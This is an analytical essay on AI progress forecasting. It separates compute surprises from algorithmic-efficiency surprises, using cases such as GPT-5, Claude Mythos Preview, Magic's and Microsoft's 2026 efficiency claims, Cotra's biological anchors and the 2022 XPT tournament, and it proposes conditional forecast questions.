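Both of the forecast's inputs were badly wrong, yet it would have been almost exactly right with the Llama 2 slope and only 0.10 units too low with the other slope. The errors offset each other, as did those in the climate projections of the early 1970s, which made the projections look more accurate than they were. Anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that GPT-5 arrived roughly on schedule.

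The last two rows are the more likely ones. Epoch notes that most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. If GPT-5 did too, and GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, then GPT-5 used less than a third as much compute as GPT-4.5 and less than a thirtieth of what the 100-fold expectation implied. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year over the same period, but the models that used the most were not always the best. Epoch gives the example of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly outperform its rivals.

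Two factors reduce the share of the efficiency surprise attributable to GPT-5's training methods. First, GPT-5 can reason at length before it answers and GPT-4.5 does not, so some of the gain comes from inference compute. Second, GPT-4.5 was a low starting point; the regression study discussed earlier found that it used its compute about a quarter as efficiently as the equation predicted for an OpenAI model. A fourfold shortfall equals 0.28 or 0.17 units, depending on the slope, which is between a third and a half of the efficiency surprise in the middle row. But that shortfall depends on an uncertain estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, so the direction of both surprises is much better established than their size.

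The negative compute surprise also applies only to the final training run. Based on press reports of OpenAI's projected spending, Epoch estimates that the company's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than it did for GPT-4.5. A forecaster who predicted OpenAI's overall investment would have had no reason to record a shortfall.

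Epoch expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months, and at that rate reasoning would soon make up a large part of total training compute. Further growth would then require larger training runs, so Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. It acknowledged that shortages of good pre-training data or of tasks for reinforcement learning could prevent this. GPT-6 Astra has since come out, but Epoch has not published a compute figure for it, so the prediction remains untested.

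### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes both internal and public benchmarks. A straight line through eight of its leading models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6 in February, rises by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, which puts it roughly five months ahead of the trend.

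Anthropic also measured how much steeper progress had become. If the trend bends at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it bends at Opus 4.6, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of about 4.3. The larger factor covers only two months, and Mythos Preview is the only model after the bend. If Anthropic had announced the same model five months later, it would have fallen on the old trend line. The 5.8 points are a better measure of the surprise than either ratio.

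The natural expectation for efficiency is that Anthropic's methods would keep improving as fast as before. Nobody outside the company can say how much compute the earlier trend would have predicted, because Anthropic has not published the training compute of Mythos Preview or of the models that set that trend.

It is possible to calculate how much extra compute would explain the gap by itself. At 15 points for a tenfold increase in effective compute, the slope that Cunningham and colleagues took from Epoch AI's work, 5.8 points correspond to

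10^(5.8/15) ≈ 2.4

times the compute that the trend implied. With a slope of 10 points the factor is 3.8, and with 20 points it is 1.9. This is in addition to the growth already built into the line. At Epoch's projected rate of 4.6-fold a year, a factor of 2.4 is about seven months' ordinary growth in the largest training runs, so a company could reach it simply by starting a planned large run early.

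The calculation uses a slope from a different index. Anthropic's scores are not comparable with Epoch's, and a point on one could represent more progress than a point on the other. Anthropic's models gained about 14 to 16 points a year on its index before Mythos Preview, and the best score on Epoch's index rises by 14 a year, so the points are probably of similar size. The similar yearly gains are weak evidence about the slope on compute, because they would also appear if Anthropic's compute had grown at a different rate from everyone else's.

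Anthropic attributed the jump to advances made by its human researchers but gave no details. It was addressing whether its AI systems had begun to speed up its research, so it was contrasting human work with AI work. Outsiders can't tell from the statement whether the advances were better methods, the ability to train a larger model, or both. Anthropic knows how much compute it used and could settle the question, but it has not done so.

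Outsiders suggested that Anthropic had used more compute than its trend implied. They pointed to the price of Mythos Preview, the size of the clusters available to Anthropic, and leaked information that the model belongs to a new class above Opus. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated that Anthropic had enlarged or improved its pre-training. This evidence is indirect, and price and cluster size are weak indicators of training compute, as explained earlier. A run of about 10²⁷ FLOP would have been close to the long-term trend for the industry's largest models. But it could still have been unusually large for Anthropic, which is what matters when comparing Mythos Preview with Anthropic's earlier models.

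Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, offers a partial test of whether Mythos Preview gained from its size or from better methods. Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 point above the old trend line, which Anthropic considers within the normal variation. Methods that improve every model should have raised its score more, so this result is some evidence that Mythos Preview gained from its size. But Anthropic may have built Opus 4.7 on a base model that predates the new methods, or the methods may help only at large scale, like the scale-dependent innovations described earlier. If Anthropic used Mythos Preview's outputs to train Opus 4.7, the smaller model's score also partly reflects the compute used to train the larger one.

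The size of the jump is also in some doubt. Anthropic may have tuned its models more towards its internal benchmarks than public ones. The technology writer Ramez Naam converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch's public scale and got a less impressive result, but he used an AI model for the conversion, and at least one other score in his chart does not match the published figure.

A forecaster who was equally unsure about Anthropic's compute and its efficiency should divide the 5.8 points evenly between them. On the 15-point slope, that means Anthropic used about 1.6 times the expected compute, about 1.6 times as efficiently as expected. Opus 4.7 is a reason to attribute somewhat more to compute, and Anthropic's statement is a weaker reason to attribute more to efficiency. The evidence is consistent with either compute or efficiency explaining nearly all of the 5.8 points.

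### The efficiency claims of autumn 2026

In September and October 2026, two companies announced large gains in pre-training efficiency. These cases reverse the usual problem, because the developers say how much capability they get per unit of compute and outsiders have to decide whether to believe them.

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, published *&gt;10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) on 8 September. The paper reports that Magic's methods can match the leading open-weight base models, meaning pre-trained models whose parameters anyone can download, with less than a tenth of the compute. It measures loss in bits per byte of text so that models that divide text into different tokens can be compared. Magic trained a series of models of increasing size and fitted a curve to their losses. It used the curve to estimate how much compute its methods would need to match each rival,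 then divided the rival's compute by that amount.

| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private computer code | 29 times | 48 times | 31 times | 47 times |
| Recent research papers | 24 times | 45 times | 41 times | 35 times |
| Worked solutions to mathematics problems | 72 times | 127 times | 58 times | 15 times |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is the most useful comparison because Microsoft uses it too. It has 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. The six-times rule gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Magic says it matched the model with about a fiftieth of that, for around $0.5 million, and then trained another model with ten times as much.

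Taken at face value, a 48-fold gain corresponds to 17 points. V4 Pro came out earlier in the same year, so even Ho's fast rate of tenfold a year would explain fewer than 10 of those points. But several features of the comparison make the multiplier larger than the advantage in method.

DeepSeek trained V4 Pro, like the 8-billion-parameter Llama model discussed earlier, on a very large amount of text for its number of active parameters. The corrected Chinchilla formula implies that a model with the best balance of parameters and training text would have reached the same loss with about a third of V4 Pro's compute. The formula describes ordinary models, not mixtures of experts, so this figure is only a rough guide. But if Magic chose its balance to minimise loss, a factor of about three in its multiplier comes from DeepSeek's decision to save on running costs.

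The results also depend on the test text. DeepSeek emphasised multilingual data more for V4, The Decoder reports. Compute spent on other languages does little to reduce the loss on computer code. Magic aims to build the best model for coding and AI research and deliberately gives less weight to subjects such as sport and local news. Its advantage over V4 Pro is 120-fold on computer science papers and 21-fold on mathematics papers. For the worked mathematics solutions, Magic used text written by another model, Kimi K3, which may favour any developer whose training data contains similar writing. Magic tested its methods on 167 subjects, and the multiplier varies between them.

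The multiplier is also sensitive to small errors in the loss. On private code, Magic's most recent tenfold increase in compute lowered its loss from 0.202 to 0.194 bits per byte, and the increase before that lowered it from 0.222 to 0.202. The losses of V4 Pro and the smaller V4 Flash differ by only 0.004 bits per byte. A measurement error of that size would change the multiplier by a factor of between 1.6 and about 3.

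Magic removed test documents that overlapped with its training data, and the inference company Fireworks confirmed the rival models' scores on its own software. This check was useful because Magic had found faults in some of the publicly available software. The check did not cover the losses of Magic's own models, the compute Magic used, or the choice of test text.

The claim also concerns open models, because developers of the leading closed models don't release their base versions. Magic cites figures that imply gains over Kimi K2 of 2.5-fold for Kimi K3 and 3.3-fold for Meta's Muse Spark. Dividing Magic's 31-fold advantage over Kimi K2 on code by those factors leaves an advantage of about 12-fold over Kimi K3 and 9-fold over Muse Spark. These numbers come from different tests, but they suggest that Magic's lead over the best current methods is well below 48-fold. OpenAI or Anthropic may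 also have made many of the same improvements privately.

#### Microsoft's MAI-Base-2

Microsoft announced on 15 October that it had finished pre-training MAI-Base-2. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reports the company's claim that the model was 4 to 12 times as efficient in pre-training as DeepSeek V4 Pro, measured in FLOP. A gain of that size corresponds to 6 to 11 points.

*Reading MAI's efficiency gain. How to pick architectures like serious people*, a commentary on the previous model's technical report, explains how Microsoft calculates such gains when it compares its own designs. Microsoft fits a curve to the losses of a series of baseline models and calculates each new design's compute-equivalent gain over that curve. It can also use training time instead of compute, but the two methods often give different results because a design that requires fewer operations may run more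 slowly on real chips.

The method works well inside one company, but Microsoft doesn't have a series of DeepSeek models trained at many sizes. To compare its models with V4 Pro, it has to either extend a curve from very few DeepSeek models or use a curve fitted to its own models, as Magic does. The two approaches give the same answer only if both companies' losses fall at the same rate with compute. In Magic's results on code, the multiplier is 29 against V4 Flash and 48 against V4 Pro, two models from the same DeepSeek generation, so the rates probably differ.

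Microsoft's chief of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, went further at a meeting with employees. According to a Business Insider report relayed in Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*, he called the model stronger than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said it used a quarter of the compute. He also said it used "12 times less computation than was used for DeepSeek", without specifying which DeepSeek model.

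If he meant V4 Pro, the claim cannot be literally true of the finished model. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft used 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for 38 days and that the model has 80 billion active parameters. A twelfth of V4 Pro's compute is about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. If training had used only that much, each chip would have averaged just 15 trillion operations a second, and the model would have been trained on fewer than 2 trillion tokens. He presumably meant that Microsoft's methods could match DeepSeek's loss with a twelfth of the compute.

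The published details allow a rough estimate of how much compute the model actually used. NVIDIA reports a record 1,648 trillion operations per second for each of its newer GB300 chips when training DeepSeek-V3. At that speed, 16,000 chips would perform 8.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 38 days, a reasonable ceiling for the slower GB200. A lower estimate comes from assuming that Microsoft used as much text as it did for its previous model, MAI-Base-1. *MAI-1*, a technical note on Microsoft's models, lists 35 billion active parameters and 33.4 trillion training tokens for that model. Training 80 billion active parameters on the same amount of text would take 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

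MAI-Base-2 therefore probably used between 1.7 and 9 times as much compute as V4 Pro, and between 2.3 and 12 times as much as MAI-Base-1. It is likely to be better than both partly because Microsoft used more compute to train it. Both ranges span more than a factor of five because Microsoft's token count is missing from these reports. With that count, the uncertainty would shrink to about the 25 per cent typical of the six-times rule.

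If Suleyman meant his remark about OpenAI literally, it also implies that GPT-5.6 Sol's base model used four times Microsoft's total, or between 6 × 10²⁵ and 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is far below the 2 × 10²⁷ that Epoch's projected growth gives for the largest training run of early 2026, and it fits Ho's impression that training compute has grown little. This evidence is thin because it rests on a second-hand report of one sentence and leaves out reinforcement learning. Suleyman said Microsoft made the comparison privately, using technical information it had about OpenAI's models, so nobody outside the two companies can repeat it.

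#### What would verify the claims

Both companies could start by publishing the active parameters, the number of tokens and the compute used at each stage, including any text that other models generated for training. Microsoft AI (2026) reported that it used no synthetic data from language models to pre-train the model before MAI-Base-2, and that it tried to remove such text from the data it collected. If Microsoft kept to that policy, its operation count leaves out less compute than that of a developer who trains on a stronger model's outputs. Magic names data curation as one source of its gains, so the same question about model-generated text applies to its data.

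In the strongest test, an independent laboratory would choose the text. It could collect new documents after both companies had fixed their models, covering several languages and subjects the companies did not favour, and measure every model's loss on them. It would need both the smaller models and the largest in each series, because the multiplier depends on the whole curve and one model gives only a single point. The laboratory could also train small models with each company's design on the same public text, to separate the effect of better data from that of better design.

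Even a confirmed advantage in loss might not make a model better at useful work. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* reported pre-training measures for that model's base version separately from the finished model's results on science and coding tests. MAI-Base-2 is still in post-training, so it has no finished version yet. Exame reports that Microsoft intends to license MAI-Base-2's parameters to trusted partners. Those partners could measure its loss on their own text and, once post-training is complete, compare its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known.

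## Whether past forecasts missed the compute or the efficiency

Few forecasters have written down separate predictions for spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, so the expectations of the rest have to be reconstructed. Two detailed sets of separate predictions, from 2020 and 2022, both underestimated progress, but the larger error was in efficiency in the 2020 set and in compute in the 2022 set.

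### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a forecast of when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning roughly a model able to do almost any job a person can do remotely. She first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods, using comparisons with the human brain and evolution (the "biological anchors"). She then estimated when a developer could afford that much compute, which required forecasts of spending, computation per dollar and how fast better methods would reduce the compute needed.

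Cotra's inputs for the mid-2020s appear in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* and in her own *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). The table lists them alongside later estimates.

| Input | Cotra's 2020 forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar, 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP (Cotra's 2022 revision) |
| Cost of the largest training run, 2025 | $1 billion | About $120 million (Grok-3 at Cotra's revised price) |
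| Compute of the largest training run, 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP (cost times computation per dollar) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Epoch AI's figure for Grok-3) |
| Yearly growth in efficiency | About 1.3-fold | About 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) |

Cotra's forecast of compute was almost exactly right, but only because two errors of nearly a factor of ten cancelled. She expected developers to spend about eight times as much as they did, and each dollar to buy about a tenth as much computation as it did. The cost of Grok-3 is a rough estimate, and her forecast also covered unreleased models, so Grok-3 may not have been the largest run. The two errors would still roughly cancel if either figure changed moderately.

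Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) is more favorable to Cotra on spending and price, because it compares yearly growth rates rather than levels. It relies on John Crox's comparison of Epoch AI data with Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of it. By this account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Compute itself grew 3.6-fold a year, and efficiency grew 3.0-fold, compared with the 1.3-fold they had expected for efficiency.

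Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 gives expected compute growth of about 2.8-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency therefore accounts for about three quarters of the error in the growth rate, and compute for one quarter. Alexander notes that the forecasters did not account for training runs getting longer, which explains much of why their compute forecast was too low.

The three-quarters share is uncertain because it depends on the efficiency figure of 3.0, which matches Ho and colleagues' very uncertain estimate. Efficiency explains only about a third of the error if the true rate was 1.5, the low end of their interval, and nearly nine tenths if it was 10, Anson Ho's more recent judgement.

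Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 1.7 a year, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three and a half years, reasoning that researchers can improve a narrow benchmark directly but would have to make progress on several problems at once to train a transformative model.

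Without that adjustment, her efficiency error would still have been about 70 per cent as large, taking 3.0 as the outcome. That remaining error came from her evidence. Alexander argues that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while frontier work still had many.

#### What she changed in 2022

In her 2022 update, Cotra corrected her estimate of the price of computation. She had based the original figure on an older Nvidia chip, ordinary rental prices, and chips running at a third of their peak speed. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful, large companies paid two to three times less, and utilisation had risen to about half. Together these corrections raised her estimate of computation per dollar in 2020 nearly tenfold. She still assumed it would double every two and a half years.

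She also became less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025, because technology companies had suffered a market downturn. Combining the new price with the old spending figure would have given a forecast of 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP for 2025, about eight times Grok-3's compute, because it would have corrected only one of two offsetting errors.

She added the possibility that algorithmic progress would speed up through more investment and the use of AI systems to do research. Her list of changes towards shorter timelines did not include a new estimate of the historical rate of algorithmic progress. A reader asked in the comments whether she still assumed a doubling every 2.5 years when others now estimated one every year. Her median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to 2040, partly because she now thought that automating AI research would be enough.

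#### The date and the inputs

When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's version of the model, its estimate for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. The growth rates therefore mattered a great deal within the model, but they were not necessarily its main fault. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the serious mistake was the estimate of how much compute such an AI would require, which is the hard part of the problem. A lower requirement would also bring the date forward, but no one can check the requirement until such a system exists. The growth rates can be checked now, so they are better evidence of how forecasters err, whether or not the anchors are sound.

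Cotra's compute forecast was accurate for 2025 but may become less so. She expected spending to grow much more slowly after that year, doubling every two to two and a half years. Even with the fall in prices she expected, training compute would then grow less than twofold a year, compared with the 4.6-fold a year that Epoch AI projected in 2025. If Ho is right that training compute has recently grown little, Cotra's forecast will stay close for longer.

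### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected forecasts from 80 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, and 89 experts on catastrophic risks. It ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three of its questions correspond to Cotra's inputs. They covered compute spending on the largest AI experiment, the lowest price of a given amount of computing speed, and how much more efficiently developers would be able to train an image classifier than at the time of AlexNet.

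Hadshar converted the answers to the units of Cotra's model. The ranges run between the groups' median 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Quantity | Superforecasters' median | Range | Epoch AI's estimate by early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run by the end of 2024 | $35 million | $10 million to $70 million | About $50 million (GPT-4, trained in 2022) |
| Computation per dollar, 2024 | 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
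| Halving time of compute needed for image classification, 2024 to 2030 | 1.6 years | 1.5 to 3.4 years | 0.75 years (from past data) |

GPT-4 had probably exceeded the median spending forecast before the tournament closed, more than two years ahead of the date in the question. The price forecast was worse, since the later estimate fell outside the range. Some of that gap arose because the question specified a chip's retail price, and large companies pay less. Some forecasters also used old data, so they predicted that computation would cost more in the future than it already did.

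Multiplying the superforecasters' median forecasts for cost and computation per dollar gives about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest training run by the end of 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had exceeded that by July 2024, and Grok-3, released less than two months after the deadline, used nearly 19 times the forecast amount. Unlike Cotra's errors, the superforecasters' errors on spending and price both made their compute estimate too low.

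They expected even slower growth. Between 2024 and 2050, they forecast that spending would double every 8.4 years and the price of computation would halve every 4.1 years, so compute would grow about 1.3-fold a year. They expected efficiency to grow about 1.5-fold a year. Crox's figures, taken from Epoch AI, are 3.6-fold for compute and 3.0-fold for efficiency. Measured against those, compute accounts for about 60 per cent of the error.

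This comparison is partly unfair to the superforecasters, because growth averaged over 26 years should be lower than growth during a boom. Even so, their medians imply that the largest training run in 2050 would cost only about $300 million, while Cotra thought a company might spend $100 billion by 2040. Many superforecasters started from current costs, which some teams believed had been stable at around $10 million, and applied a modest multiplier. Others argued that the growth was unsustainable, that companies were cutting costs, or that a shortage of text would keep models small.

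In Cotra's model, the superforecasters' inputs move the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090, and their forecast of slow spending growth is the largest single cause. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* repeats the exercise with an Epoch AI model that derives the compute requirement from scaling laws, and spending growth again makes the most difference.

According to Hadshar, the experts' forecasts were generally closer to Cotra's, by about an order of magnitude. Their spending forecasts started much higher than the superforecasters' and came down after discussion, which made them less accurate. But only 14 to 21 experts answered these questions, and no more than six of them specialised in AI.

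#### The same forecasters on benchmarks

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on four measures of AI progress. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
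| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters forecast less compute and also gave less probability to the benchmark results. The first error may have caused the second. There is support for this explanation in the case of some earlier surprises. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update pointed out that the unexpectedly high MATH and MMLU scores of that period came from fairly simple, mostly familiar techniques combined with massive compute.

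The tournament can't show whether forecasters missed the compute or the efficiency. They were never asked what MATH score they would expect if the largest training run cost $35 million, or $500 million, so there is no forecast for a given level of spending to compare with the result. The Olympiad result also came after developers had learned to train models to reason at length, which involves inference compute as well as better methods. And forecasters might underestimate both compute and benchmark scores because they expect all technology to change slowly, although this group was too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture.

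More recent forecasters have predicted scores more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40 per cent on FrontierMath, where the actual score was 40.7, and 60 per cent on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, where the actual score was 72.6. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the median was 20 points too low. Because the forecasters were asked only about scores, even the nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast could contain offsetting errors like those in Cotra's compute figure.

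### Two records that point to different inputs

Cotra's forecast growth rates were fairly close for compute but much too low for efficiency. The superforecasters were too low on both, and their compute error was about four times hers on a logarithmic scale. This comparison of compute errors does not depend on the disputed rate of efficiency growth, and it does not support the idea that forecasters habitually miss one input and get the other right.

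There are only two records, and they aren't independent. Both cover the same investment boom, and the later estimates come largely from one organisation, Epoch AI. If the boom had ended in 2023, the superforecasters' caution about spending might have looked wise.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* relays a claim that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, built on Cotra's model and replaced its anchors with his own estimates of the compute required. The group's later forecasting model predicts when an AI will be so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the model's original version used METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete to set the effective compute needed to reach that point.

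A grader could not tell from the predicted date alone whether such a model was wrong about compute, efficiency or the threshold. They would have to check the model's assumptions about compute growth and efficiency growth separately against what happened.

### Writing a forecast that can be divided later

Asking directly about effective compute does not solve the problem. In a 2025 pilot with the organisers of the XPT, METR asked forecasters about a threefold acceleration in AI progress, defined by the growth of effective compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports signs that some participants interpreted the concepts differently despite careful definitions. Questions are clearer to forecasters when they ask about quantities that somebody will publish.

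The forecasting site Metaculus has asked forecasters to predict the most compute ever used to train an AI system. Its question *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used* resolved for one date at 321,000 petaFLOPS-days. A petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, so this is about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Answers to this question show how much compute forecasters expected, but not what they expected it to achieve.

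A forecast that can be divided needs both halves, for the same model, and a rule for settling the compute. Open-weight models are the most practical subject because anyone can count their parameters. One possible question is:

- **The model.** Among models released in 2027 whose parameters anyone can download, take the one with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 31 December 2027.
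- **Its compute.** How many FLOP did the developer use for its pre-training and later training, including reinforcement learning but not the training of any teacher model? Give a median and an 80 per cent range.
- **Its score.** What will it score if the answer is 10^24.5, 10^25, 10^25.5 or 10^26 FLOP? Give a median and an 80 per cent range for each.
- **Settlement.** Use the total in the developer's technical report if it covers these stages. Otherwise calculate it from the published parameters, training tokens and reinforcement-learning compute. If those are missing, use Epoch AI's estimate, unless Epoch inferred it from benchmark scores or labels it speculative. If no figure qualifies by 30 June 2028, score only the overall forecast of capability.

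The question should also specify the index's version and scale, since Epoch AI can revise both. Testers should record the tokens used per task so that an analyst can account for inference compute.

Suppose a forecaster expects 10^25.5 FLOP and gives these invented medians, with a range of 7 points either side:

| Training compute | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 10^24.5 FLOP | 155 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 162.5 |
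| 10^25.5 FLOP | 170 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 177.5 |

The winning model then uses 10^26 FLOP and scores 174, which is 4 points above the forecast. But the forecaster had expected 177.5 from that much compute, so the compute surprise is +7.5 and the efficiency surprise is −3.5. The efficiency surprise is well within the stated range, so it is no reason to think that the methods were unusually poor. If the actual compute had fallen between two of the listed levels, a straight line between their scores would have given the expected score.

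The forecasts' ranges matter as much as their medians. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted by Alexander, criticised Cotra's model as overconfident because it treated price trends and algorithmic efficiency as single values.

Forecasters should also give an overall forecast of the score and check that it agrees with their conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each level of compute is. People don't always make their forecasts consistent unprompted. Hadshar notes that in the survey that closed the XPT, superforecasters gave a 3.75 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year by 2070, but only a 3 per cent chance that it would do so by 2100.

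A conditional forecast can also account for differences between the developers at each level of compute. A developer that can afford 10^26 FLOP probably has better researchers and data than one that can afford 10^25, so the expected score may rise faster between those levels than it would if one company trained for longer. Forecasters who allow for this should say so, because a later reader may otherwise mistake the steeper line for a belief about the effect of compute alone.

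## How each kind of surprise should change a forecast

The usual argument is that an efficiency surprise should raise long-range forecasts more than a compute surprise. Budgets are limited, so a developer that spends more than expected has only brought later spending forward, and progress comes sooner but eventually reaches about the same level. If the developer instead gets more capability than expected from its compute, the gain is permanent. It will improve all later training runs, and rivals will copy it. People who argue this also assume that the two kinds of surprise are independent, so news about compute should not change the forecast of efficiency.

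### The invented example two years later

In the earlier example, a forecaster predicted 160 and the model scored 168. Suppose the forecaster had also expected training compute to grow by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year (about 4.5-fold) and efficiency by 0.5 (about 3.2-fold). At 10 points per order of magnitude, the score would rise 11.5 points a year, so the old forecast for two years later was 183. The new forecast depends on what the forecaster concludes from the higher score.

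| Conclusion | Calculation | Forecast two years on |
|---|---|---|
| The extra compute was a one-off, and later models return to the old path | 160 + 2 × 11.5 | 183 |
| The extra compute or efficiency lasts, but growth is unchanged | 168 + 2 × 11.5 | 191 |
| The efficiency gain lasts, and efficiency growth doubles to 1.0 a year | 168 + 2 × 16.5 | 201 |

The middle row is the same for both kinds of surprise because the score depends on compute multiplied by efficiency. A better method multiplies the value of all later compute, and extra compute also multiplies the value of all later methods if later models use it too. The forecast in the last row would also be 201 if compute growth, instead of efficiency growth, rose by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year.

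An efficiency gain can also belong in the first row. The developer may have combined in one model several improvements that it would otherwise have introduced over the next two years. Its methods would then be only temporarily ahead of schedule.

The size of the update depends on whether the gain will persist and whether the growth rate has changed. Whether the surprise came from compute or efficiency matters only as evidence about those two questions. Suppose the forecaster thinks extra compute is equally likely to be a one-off or to last. The average forecast is then 187. For an efficiency gain, the forecaster might give a 10 per cent chance to a one-off, 70 per cent to a lasting gain and 20 per cent to faster growth, for an average of 192. A forecaster who gave both kinds of gain the same probabilities would make the same forecast for both.

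While compute was undisclosed, the best estimate was that 2.9 points of the 8-point error came from compute and 5.1 from efficiency. If the compute part fades and the efficiency part lasts, the two-year forecast is about 188.

### Whether extra compute uses up later spending

The idea that compute growth must soon hit a limit goes back at least to 2018, when OpenAI published "AI and Compute". "AI and Compute" showed that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, compared with about every two years between 1959 and 2012. OpenAI expected cost to limit this growth eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would end soon.

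Ryan Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated when it would have to end. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. The price of computation was falling only tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so most of the growth had to come from higher spending. By his calculation, the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.13 to 1.39 years. He assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. Getting from $10 million to $20 billion takes 3.3 tenfold increases, so

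time left = 3.3 × (1.13 to 1.39 years) ≈ 3.7 to 4.6 years

For a government, he assumed a limit of $200 billion, or 1 per cent of US GDP, about the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. That allowed five to six years. New hardware that made computation another thousand times cheaper would add three or four more. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years, and stressed that it might end sooner. (His footnotes confuse the years needed for a tenfold increase with the number of tenfold increases in a year. Correcting this shortens the private limit slightly, to between 3.5 and 4.2 years.)

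The trend ended well before anyone reached these limits. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reports that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. AlphaGo Zero had already used 300,000 times as much in 2017, so the multiple only doubled in about three years. CSET concluded that the earlier growth could not continue, because training was expensive, chips were scarce and very large models were hard to spread over many processors.

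Growth continued, but more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest run it knows of, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute had grown tenfold a year for seven years after AlphaGo Zero, a run in late 2024 would have used about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Grok 4, released in mid-2025, used about 3,000 times less. Carey was right that the trend could not last, but a forecaster who relied on his spending limits would have predicted its end years too late.

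#### Success raises the limit

Carey based his private limit on what the richest technology companies were already spending on research. Much younger companies now spend more than that on compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023.

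These totals include serving customers and running experiments, so they exceed the cost of any one training run. If OpenAI put a tenth of its 2026 budget into a single run, it would spend $5 billion, only a quarter of Carey's private limit. But the totals do show that the limit on spending can move. Better models bring in customers, and Epoch AI found that after each company reached $1 billion in annualised revenue, that revenue grew tenfold a year at Anthropic and 3.4-fold a year at OpenAI, although Anthropic's growth later slowed to sevenfold.

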